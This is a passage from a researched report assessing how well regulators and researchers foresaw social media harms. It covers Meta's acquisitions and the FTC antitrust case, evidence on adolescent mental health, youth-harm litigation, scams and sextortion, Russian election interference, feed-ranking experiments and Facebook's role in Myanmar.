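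The fine was well under 1 percent of the price of WhatsApp, and the Commission left its approval in place. It said that it had other grounds for approving the deal and had already assessed what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts. This is a reasonable defense of the competition analysis, but it is less reassuring about privacy, which the merger reviewers had left to data protection authorities, who had no power to stop the merger.

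### What Lear found

In 2019 the CMA paid the economic consultancy Lear to review decisions like these. The decisions concerned Instagram, Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze, Amazon's purchase of the Book Depository, and two takeovers among travel search sites. CMA (2019) lists the review's questions, which included whether each clearance had been reasonable "based on the evidence available at the time" and how the market had developed afterward. Asking these questions separately helps guard against hindsight bias.

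Lear found some fault with the analysis in every case, but stressed that the gaps were fully visible only in hindsight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *CMA publishes digital merger retrospective and calls for views*. In the Instagram and Waze cases, Lear found that the OFT had not looked closely enough at advertising. Both apps are free to users, so a merger was most likely to raise prices for advertisers, but the OFT had concentrated on the apps. Lear thought the Instagram clearance might have removed a challenger to Facebook from the market. It also accepted that Instagram might have grown as it did because Facebook gave it money, engineers and an advertising system.

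The review also found that Google, Amazon and Facebook bought 299 companies between 2008 and 2018. The economist Elena Argentesi and her co-authors, who turned the review into an academic paper, report that nearly 60 percent of these were four years old or younger when bought. A company that young often has no revenue and hasn't settled on a product, so an authority has little to base a forecast on. Lear suggested that authorities pay more attention to the price. A buyer who offers far more than a business could plausibly earn on its own may be paying to eliminate a competitor. But a high price can also be an honest bet on growth, and Instagram turned out to be worth much more than the $1 billion Facebook paid.

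The CMA soon applied this thinking when it ordered Facebook in 2021 to sell Giphy, a library of short animated images. One reason was that Giphy might have become a competitor in advertising. Facebook sold it in 2023 for $53 million, far less than it had paid. The CMA was more willing than the OFT had been to protect a potential competitor, but its forecast is just as hard to check, because nobody can know whether an independent Giphy would have built a serious advertising business.

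| Exercise | Harm | Named? | Mechanism given? | Ranked as important? | Action aimed at it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC reports, 2010 and 2012 | Misuse of personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advice and a request to Congress | Foreseen |
| FTC order on Facebook | Misuse of personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weakly monitored | Foreseen |
| FTC order on Facebook | Political manipulation | No | No | No | No | Missed |
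| OFT on Instagram | Loss of a future rival | Yes | In part | No | No | Partly foreseen, if the harm occurred |
| FTC on Instagram | Loss of a future rival | No reasons given | No reasons given | No reasons given | No | Cannot be graded |
| European Commission on WhatsApp | Loss of a future rival | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly foreseen, if the harm occurred |
| European Commission on WhatsApp | Combining users' data | Yes | Yes | No | Fine for misleading information only | Partly foreseen |

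### The FTC's case against Meta

The FTC has lost the only trial on the disputed question of whether Facebook's purchases did lasting damage to competition. In December 2020 the agency sued over Instagram and WhatsApp, two takeovers it had let through. It argued that buying them had protected a monopoly Facebook had held since 2011 in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Judge James Boasberg heard more than six weeks of evidence and ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

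Congress lets the FTC seek an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Boasberg therefore concluded that the FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly in 2025, whatever had been true when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp.

Boasberg then decided which apps were in the market. The FTC counted Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. He added TikTok and YouTube, because all the large apps had come to offer much the same thing. Americans now spend only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They spend most of the rest watching videos from strangers, chosen by a recommender system. The evidence also showed that people moved between the apps when one was unavailable, as when TikTok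 briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025.

Because the apps are free, the court measured market share mainly by the time people spent on them. Meta had about 30 percent of the time spent on the six apps. The FTC's own expert estimated that Meta's share without YouTube was 54 percent, down from 58 percent in 2022. American courts rarely find a monopoly below about 65 percent.

The FTC also claimed that Meta had made its apps worse by filling them with advertisements and neglecting posts from friends. Boasberg rejected this claim based on Meta's experiments. When Facebook showed some people no advertisements, they spent only 7 percent more time on it. Raising or lowering the number of friends' posts by 20 percent made almost no difference. But people who had Reels, Instagram's copy of TikTok's short videos, spent almost 50 percent more time on the app than those Meta withheld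 it from.

The ruling weakens the charge that the approvals were an obvious failure, since strong competition did arrive. But the court made no finding about competition in 2012. Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* quotes Boasberg's remark that friend-sharing apps "may have been a market unto themselves" when the FTC approved the takeovers. He also left open whether Meta's apps, though better than a decade earlier, were still worse than they would have been with more competition. Lear had faced the same difficulty in judging what would have happened to Instagram with more competition.

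The FTC gave notice of an appeal in January 2026. It still maintains that Meta kept its position by "buying its most significant competitive threats", in the words of one FTC official. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit*, reported that observers expected the ruling to be hard to overturn. One reason is that Boasberg treated the market and Meta's power in it as mainly questions of fact, on which appeal courts usually defer to the trial judge. Meta defended the ruling in August (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026), and the FTC was still pressing the court to revive the case in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

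The OFT's forecast that competition would survive came partly true, but not for the reasons it gave. It expected pressure from other photo apps, but the pressure came from TikTok, which reached the United States only in 2018. TikTok's growth there was also partly due to a takeover, as its Chinese owner had bought Musical.ly, an app already popular with American teenagers, and merged the two. The FTC erred the other way, underestimating competition by leaving TikTok out of the market it defined in 2020. Boasberg noted that his own rulings of 2021 and 2022 on whether to dismiss the case had not mentioned the app either. Users and advertisers may have been worse off in the six years before TikTok arrived, but a forecaster in 2012 could only have guessed which company would challenge Facebook.

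The case also complicates Collingridge's idea of entrenchment. Facebook's hold on the market looked entrenched in 2020 but weakened within five years. Ranking by recommender system became more entrenched over the same period, because Meta adopted TikTok's methods to compete with it. Since the companies were competing for people's time, the court treated a feature that raised time spent by half as evidence that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted. The parent of a 13-year-old might well disagree, but neither the court nor the OFT had to consider that question.

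## Evidence of harm to individual users

Time spent on an app counted in Meta's favor in court, but it doesn't show whether people are better off. Psychologists and economists have argued about that for more than a decade, mostly with teenagers in mind. The answer affects the grades because, while fraud plainly occurred, a document that left out depression may have missed a large harm, a small one or, according to some researchers, hardly any.

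### How researchers look for harm to mental health

Most studies ask people how much they use social media and how they feel, then look for a link. Heavy users usually report feeling a little worse. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, 2019) analyzed surveys of more than 355,000 teenagers and found that digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their well-being. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in 2022 that this analysis combined social media with television and computer games, and girls with boys. Among girls, they found a correlation of roughly 0.2 for social media alone, which would account for about 4 percent of the differences.

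Neither figure shows causation, since depression may lead girls to spend more time on Instagram. Luisa Fassi and colleagues (2025) found that British teenagers with a mental health condition spent about 50 minutes a day more on social media than others, but this could be a cause or a result of their condition.

Trends over time also leave the cause uncertain. In October 2018 Woods and Perrin told the Commons committee that recorded self-harm among girls aged 13 to 16 had risen by 68 percent in the years after 2011, while social media use was growing fast. They added that American teenage suicide rates had risen from 2010 to 2015 after falling for almost two decades, but acknowledged that causation was much harder to prove. Teenagers' lives changed in other ways during those years, and some American hospitals began to screen more girls for depression and to record self-harm more fully.

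Cohort studies follow the same people for several years, so they can test whether heavier social media use comes before depressive symptoms or after them. Two large recent ones reached different results. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child used social media more than was usual for that child, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later, while a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. They reported in January 2026 that heavier use did not predict more anxiety or depression a year later, for girls or for boys. The American children were younger, which may explain part of the difference. Both teams also relied on children's own reports of their use, which people estimate poorly.

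Facebook's early spread was closer to an experiment. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in batches over the next two years or so. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched the opening dates to a health survey that many colleges give their students. They compared changes in answers at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Anything making students unhappy nationwide would have affected both groups.

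Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived at their colleges. (A change of 0.1 standard deviations moves a person in the middle of the scale past about 4 percent of other people.) By one estimate, the worsening was about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. It was larger among students who might have compared themselves unfavorably with others, such as those who lived off campus or were overweight. The result assumes that, without Facebook, students' mental health would have changed in the same way at colleges that got it early and those that got it late.

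Facebook had no News Feed in those years, so this harm came from looking at other people's pages, without ranking by engagement. The survey answers already existed when FTC staff wrote their 2008 report, so an agency could have commissioned much the same analysis then, but it did not appear until 2022.

### Paying people to leave

The cleanest way to test whether a platform harms its users is to choose at random who stops using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,897 American adults through Facebook advertisements and paid some of them $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Weeks after the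 payments ended, they still used Facebook over a fifth less than the comparison group.

A much larger experiment took place before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a partnership with Meta in which unpaid academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. The experiment included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27 percent were offered $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the experiment measures the effect of five more weeks away. Afterward, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

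People who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations and people who left Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result could more easily be due to chance, because it no longer met the threshold the team had set in advance after they adjusted for the 61 outcomes they measured.

The title of Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), an economics blog's post about the experiment, is a fair question. Allcott and colleagues offered several comparisons:

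| Difference in emotional state | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram, all participants | 0.04 |
| Leaving Facebook, all participants | 0.06 |
| Leaving Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 | 0.11 |
| Earning $50,000 to $100,000 instead of less than $50,000 | 0.16 |
| An average psychological treatment, such as cognitive behavioral therapy | 0.27 |
| Decline among Americans aged 18 to 24 from 2008 to 2022, on a different scale | 0.37 |
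| Being a Republican instead of a Democrat | 0.48 |

The effect on the average person was small, roughly equal to 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The effect for young women was larger and matches what many parents feared about Instagram. But the team had not planned that comparison in advance, and testing enough subgroups will usually turn up an effect by chance. Facebook's effect was concentrated among people over 35, a group that people had worried about much less.

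Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about teenagers. It had no participants under 18, and less than 1 percent of the people Meta invited took part. Tracking software also showed that people who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, so the experiment mostly compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube. If all of these apps are bad for people, the measured effect of leaving Instagram will understate the harm it does.

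The team also applied the usual non-experimental methods to the same participants. The results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, which is a reason to give the hundreds of correlational studies less weight than their number suggests.

### The dispute over teenagers

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health. He relies on the timing of increases in anxiety, depression and self-harm, which occurred in several countries in the early 2010s, especially among girls. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found no effects or small, mixed ones. She thinks young people who already have problems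 often use social media more. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies also concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

Reviews of the experiments have not settled the matter. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 of them and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had included studies lasting a day or less, even though people who give up a habit may feel worse before they feel better. Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues (2025) pooled 32 trials in which people cut down on social media or stopped using it, and found a small improvement in well-being of about 0.17 standard deviations.

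Much of the disagreement is about effects on groups. A girl who leaves Instagram by herself may lose touch with her friends, so an experiment on individuals might miss a gain she would get if they all left. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) found some support for this. American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave. This shows that many students felt trapped, but not that leaving would have cured anyone's depression.

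A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a platform leaves 95 teenagers unaffected and five much worse off, the average effect will look trivial. Haidt's critics accept that some children come to harm online, but they doubt that social media explains most of the national trend, and no study has yet shown that it does.

So mental health belongs among the harms that occurred, though the scale of the harm is disputed. The FTC staff and the 2008 consultation missed it, but a forecaster who had predicted an epidemic caused by social media would not yet earn the top grade either.

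The evidence on compulsive use is firmer because it doesn't depend on diagnosing anyone. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment that paid American adults to cut their social media use and offered them tools to limit it. From their responses, it estimates that self-control problems accounted for 31 percent of the time spent on social media. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 45 percent of American teenagers said they spent too much time on social media, up from 36 percent in 2022.

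### What Meta's researchers found

Meta was studying the same questions with better data. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of British users and 6 percent of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

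The company replied that the one-in-three figure referred only to girls who already had body image problems. On 11 of the 12 issues it had asked about, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram made things better than worse. This is a fair correction to some of the headlines. People are also poor judges of what causes their moods, so the slides are weaker evidence of causation than a good experiment. But they do show that by 2019, the year of the British White Paper, Meta had a specific warning about a specific group, and no regulator had the power to ask for it.

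Meta also began its own experiment in 2020, working with the research firm Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week, according to court filings made public in November 2025. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and told its staff that press coverage had tainted the result, and it has since said that the method was flawed. One week is short, and people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may well report feeling better without it. Still, independent researchers had found effects in the same direction, and if Meta was confident in its explanation, it could have run a better study.

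### Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from northwest London, died in November 2017. Her inquest is important evidence because her family eventually obtained a record of what social media platforms had shown her, which parents almost never have. In the last six months of her life she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, and 2,100 of them concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest had emailed her recommendations for posts about depression.

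In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly Russell had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He found that the platforms' algorithms had shown her some material she had not requested, which led to binge periods, and that the material she viewed had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". A Pinterest executive admitted that the site had not been safe when she used it. A Meta executive said that many of the posts she had seen were safe for children.

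An inquest examines one death, so it cannot show how many other teenagers saw similar feeds. Some wider evidence comes from Florian Arendt and colleagues (2019), who surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 twice, a month apart. Those who had seen self-harm posts on Instagram by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts in the second, even after allowing for their earlier history. Something else may have made them more likely both to see the posts and to be in distress.

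In Molly's case, though, the mechanism is unusually clear. A recommender system tracked what a depressed girl lingered on and showed her more of it. None of the documents from before 2017 described this mechanism.

### The American trials

The 1996 statute that shields American platforms makes it hard to sue over posts like the ones Molly saw. Lawyers for thousands of families, schools and states have therefore argued that the injury came from design features the companies chose themselves, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications.

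The first case brought by an individual to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owed $4.2 million (Reuters, *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids*, 2026). Half of the award was compensation for depression and anxiety. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July.

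A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. State investigators had posed as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). In August the judge in the same case ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026).

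The largest case ended without a verdict. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, after an investigation that followed the 2021 newspaper reports. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle the claims of 47 states. The yearly payments would average less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

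The terms may matter more than the money. California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists, among others, these requirements for users under 18:

- a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
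- the option of a feed that is not personalized

An independent auditor will check compliance and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general, which is an improvement on Facebook's 2012 privacy order. When the states announced the settlement, it still needed a court's approval, and it left open the claims of school districts, according to Education Week (2026). The first of those claims to reach a trial date, from Kentucky, had already ended in May, when Meta settled after the other three companies had. A second Los Angeles case, brought by two teenagers, also ended in settlement, during jury selection. Meta settled on 30 October, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th-Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported Snap's agreements the following Monday. By early November, Kaley's was still the only individual's claim that a jury had decided.

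The verdict in her case shows that jurors who heard both sides thought the design of two platforms was more likely than not a substantial cause of one woman's illness. Civil juries in California do not have to be unanimous. The jurors also did not have to estimate how many other users the companies had harmed, and lawyers had picked her case from thousands as a test case. The New Mexico jury instead found that Meta had misled the public, and a company can mislead people about a danger of any size. The settlements don't establish causation, since companies often settle to avoid the risk and embarrassment of a trial.

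Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), a critical commentary, argues that the science does not support the idea of social media addiction and that lawyers have relabeled decisions about other people's posts as product defects. The second point is a serious legal objection, since newspapers also choose what to show people. The first weakens the verdict less than it seems to, because a small average effect across millions of people is compatible with a severe effect on Kaley, just as peanuts are safe for most people but dangerous for a few.

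### Fraud and sexual extortion

The FTC found in 2023 that one in four people who reported losing money to fraud since 2021 said it began on social media. Their reported losses totaled $2.7 billion, more than for any other method of contact. Actual losses must be higher, because many victims never report the fraud.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to internal documents, Meta had projected in late 2024 that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The company also estimated that its users saw 15 billion high-risk scam advertisements a day. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software put the probability of fraud at 95 percent or more, and it charged higher rates to suspicious advertisers below that threshold. A user who clicked on one scam was likely to see others, because the system that personalizes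 advertisements treated the click as a sign of interest. Meta called the 10 percent figure rough and too inclusive, and said it had reduced users' reports of scam advertisements by more than half in 18 months.

FTC staff predicted in 2008 that online advertising would become hard to police, but did not consider that a platform might earn money from fraudulent advertisements.

Sexual extortion of minors is a newer crime, at least in its present form. An offender, often abroad, poses as a girl and persuades a teenage boy to send a sexual image, then threatens to send it to everyone he knows unless he pays. The offender can meet the boy through the platform and often see his list of friends or followers there, which makes the threat possible. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations received more than 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023, involving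 at least 12,600 victims, mostly boys, and at least 20 suicides. Reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects them for the United States, rose from 10,731 in 2022 to 26,718 in 2023. Some of that rise is probably due to publicity, which encourages victims to come forward.

### Strangers and other early fears

This crime clearly resembles what officials feared in 2008, so the grades left open for their warnings about strangers using profiles to find children need some care. The FTC staff had feared that criminals would find children offline, which remained rare. In University of New Hampshire surveys of American internet users aged 10 to 17, the share who had received an unwanted sexual solicitation online in the past year fell from 19 percent in 2000 to 13 percent in 2005 and 9 percent in 2010, the decade in which teenagers joined social networks. The researchers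 also found that men who had met their victims online made up about 1 percent of arrests for sex crimes against minors in 2006. Most of these men had not pretended to be teenagers, and the victims had usually known that they were meeting an adult.

The harm that FTC staff forecast did not occur in the form they described. Companies' precautions probably don't explain this, since in 2011 most of the sites the European Commission tested still did not keep minors' profiles private by default.

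Sexual abuse and harassment can also take place entirely online. In a 2021 survey of 2,639 Americans aged 18 to 28, David Finkelhor and colleagues found that 5.4 percent had experienced online grooming by an adult before they turned 18, and 3.5 percent had experienced sexual extortion, often by people they knew. An internal Instagram survey from the same year, which the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar described to the US Senate, found that 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous week, though not all of these came from adults or strangers. British police recorded about 7,000 offenses of sexual communication with a child in 2023–24, up 89 percent in six years, but the offense was new in 2017 and police have become better at recording it.

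The predator in ENISA's story used much the same methods as today's extortionists, although the extortionists' victims are more often boys and the extortionists usually want money. ENISA's grade is therefore "foreseen". The 2008 consultation's grade remains "partly foreseen", although its respondents were right that bullying was more common.

Online bullying proved common, but it did not keep growing the way many newspapers expected. In the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's survey of high school students, 16 percent said in 2011 that someone had bullied them electronically in the past year. The figure was still 16 percent in 2023, after more than a decade of smartphones.

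## Evidence of harm to elections, public debate and physical safety

Researchers can survey students about online bullying, but they can't study an election or a massacre that way, because each happens once, to a whole country, with no comparison group. They can usually find out what people posted and how many others might have seen it, but it is much harder to find out what difference the posts made. After 2016, politicians and journalists often took proof of the posts as proof of their effect.

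### Russian interference in 2016

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St. Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media. Its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had close ties to the Kremlin. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), the IRA sent two employees to the United States to gather intelligence as early as 2014, and acted at the Russian government's direction to help Donald Trump and harm Hillary Clinton.

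Early news reports focused on the IRA's advertisements, which were a small part of its work. It spent about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements over two years, while its running costs were about $1.25 million a month. Its staff also wrote more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. They targeted African Americans more than any other group, and one of their Facebook pages, "Blacktivist", drew 11.2 million reactions, comments and shares. They persuaded some Americans to sign petitions and attend rallies. They posted more after election day, and their activity on Instagram rose by 238 percent, which suggests they wanted to divide Americans whoever won.

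The committee relied on the companies to identify the accounts, so nobody knows the full scale of the interference. But there is no longer any serious dispute that it happened. In November 2022 Prigozhin, after years of denials, said he had interfered in American elections and would continue to do so.

Facebook estimated that 126 million people could have seen the Russian posts over two years, but that figure counts everyone who might have scrolled past a single one, so it doesn't measure their effect. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in three waves between April and October 2016, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts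 these people followed, and identified the ones from accounts that Twitter had traced to the Internet Research Agency.

One percent of the respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the IRA mostly reached people who already supported Trump.

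Eady and colleagues then compared each person's views in April and late October. People who had received more Russian posts did not move toward Trump on eight campaign issues or come to see the candidates as further apart. The estimated effect on voting was a 0.18 percentage point fall in support for Trump, with a 90 percent range from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. To win, Clinton would have had to carry Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which she lost by 0.77 points. The top of the range is just above the Wisconsin margin, so it is unlikely that the tweets decided the election, though the data can't quite exclude it.

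The study was limited to Twitter, which had far fewer American users than Facebook. It recorded which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read, and it did not assign the posts at random. It also left out the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked, which reached most voters through ordinary news coverage. Still, the result fits dozens of experiments on campaign advertising, which have mostly found very small effects on votes. Those experiments are also a reason to doubt Cambridge Analytica's claims about how well its methods worked.

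Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign may have done most damage by convincing Americans that it had worked, since doubts about one election make it easier to believe that the next was stolen. In 2013 the World Economic Forum asked what would happen if a state started a "digital wildfire" of online misinformation. On present evidence, a forecast that a state would try this on a large scale would have been right, but a forecast that it would swing an American election would have been a false alarm.

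### Polarization and the feed

Researchers distinguish issue polarization, which is how far apart people's opinions on policy are, from affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. They often measure affective polarization with a "thermometer" on which people rate each party from 0 to 100.

The partnership with Meta that ran the deactivation experiment also ran the largest experiments on feeds, around the 2020 presidential election. For about three months from late September, the team changed the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers and left other volunteers' feeds unchanged. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and their colleagues published the results in 2023.

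| Change to the feed | What happened on the platform | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of ranking (about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram) | People spent much less time there. They saw more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook | None detected |
| No reshared posts (Facebook) | People saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events | None detected |
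| About a third fewer posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups (about 23,000 people on Facebook) | People saw more posts from other viewpoints and less uncivil language | None detected |

These were careful experiments with large samples, and they are strong evidence against the idea that changing the ranking would quickly calm people down. They are weaker evidence that ranking never did harm. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election, including changes that cut views of untrustworthy news by at least 24 percent. The volunteers who kept the normal feed were therefore seeing less untrustworthy news than usual.

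Later experiments did not need a platform's permission. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, the extension showed some people more of these posts and others fewer. Seeing more of them made people feel about two degrees colder toward the other party on the thermometer, and seeing fewer made people feel about two degrees warmer. Americans' feelings toward the other party usually change by about that much in three years, though nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

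*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a larger test, with 9,386 adults recruited between July and October 2024. Outside teams designed five alternative rankings for Facebook, X and Reddit, four meant to reduce polarization and one meant to add news. Of the ten outcomes the organizers chose in advance, three changed by more than chance would explain: polarization, people's experiences on the platforms and the time they spent there. Polarization fell by only about 0.03 standard deviations, half the size of the emotional improvement from leaving Facebook. The rankings also ran through a browser extension that worked only on computers, and most people use these services on phones.

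An experiment on X by Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) may explain why the 2020 tests found nothing. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved toward conservative positions on several issues, such as the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the other way did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. Almost everyone on Facebook had already had a ranked feed for years by 2020, so turning it off for three months may have been too late to undo its effects. The X experiment found no significant change in affective polarization in either direction.

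A more basic objection is that all these experiments changed feeds one person at a time. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that changing a feed also alters how people interact. For example, in an experiment on the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million people a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had voted. Researchers who checked a sample against voting records estimated that the reminder produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the recipients' friends. Comparing only people who did and did not receive the reminder would have missed most of the effect.

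The same problem would arise if ranking by engagement changed what politicians and newspapers write. In an internal Facebook report from 2019, which *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, a Polish party said the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent after a change to the ranking. Volunteers with chronological feeds would live in the same country, with the same angrier politicians, as volunteers with ranked feeds, so comparing the two groups would show no effect even if the harm to public debate were large.

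Comparing countries is a crude way around this problem. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that, over four decades, affective polarization rose faster in the United States than in 11 other rich democracies, and fell in several of them, including Germany, Sweden and Britain. People in all these countries took up social media, so if it were the main cause of polarization, the trends should look more alike. It may still have worsened polarization in the United States, where television and the parties were already driving people apart.

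### Myanmar

In 2012 a SIM card in Myanmar cost $250, and fewer people had phones or internet access there than in North Korea, according to the founder of a Yangon technology center in Frontline's interview *David Madden* (2018). Two foreign phone companies arrived in 2014 and sold SIM cards for $1.50. Facebook had about 1.2 million users in the country that year and 18 million in 2018. Phone shops set up Facebook accounts for their customers, many of whom had never used the internet.

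Myanmar was leaving military rule at the same time, and Buddhist nationalists were campaigning against Muslims, mainly the Rohingya, a minority in the western state of Rakhine. Most Rohingya had no citizenship. At a conference in Azerbaijan in November 2012, Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a technology charity in Myanmar, warned Facebook's director of global public policy about hate speech. This is the earliest warning in a timeline by Amnesty International (2022), which has campaigned for Meta to compensate the Rohingya.

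A year later Aela Callan, a journalist on a Stanford fellowship, met Facebook's head of communications to discuss hate speech and fake pages in Myanmar. She went back with Aung in March 2014. According to WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* (2018), Callan learned that only one person, based in Dublin, was reviewing posts in Burmese. She thought the company saw Myanmar as an opportunity to connect more people and gave hate speech a low priority.

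In July 2014 a false report that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook, with help from a prominent nationalist monk, Ashin Wirathu. Riots followed in Mandalay, Myanmar, where two men died, one Buddhist and one Muslim, and about 20 people were hurt. Local campaigners had tried to alert Facebook through a private group on the site but heard nothing. The government then blocked Facebook. When Matt Schissler, an academic in Yangon, asked a contact at the company about the block, he got an answer immediately.

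A Facebook official flew to Myanmar that month and promised a Burmese translation of the site's rules, which took 14 months to appear. The company also helped local groups create digital stickers with friendly messages for people to post under hateful content. The ranking software counted each sticker as a sign of interest and showed the hateful post to more people.

The warnings became more specific in 2015. In March Schissler gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters, and an employee asked him at lunch whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar. He said it could. In May David Madden told staff that Facebook risked becoming what radio had been in Rwanda, where broadcasters urged listeners to kill during the 1994 genocide. According to Stecklow's (2018) Reuters investigation, *Inside Facebook's Myanmar Operation*, Facebook had only two people reviewing posts in Burmese in early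 2015. Myanmar had about 7 million Facebook users by the end of that year.

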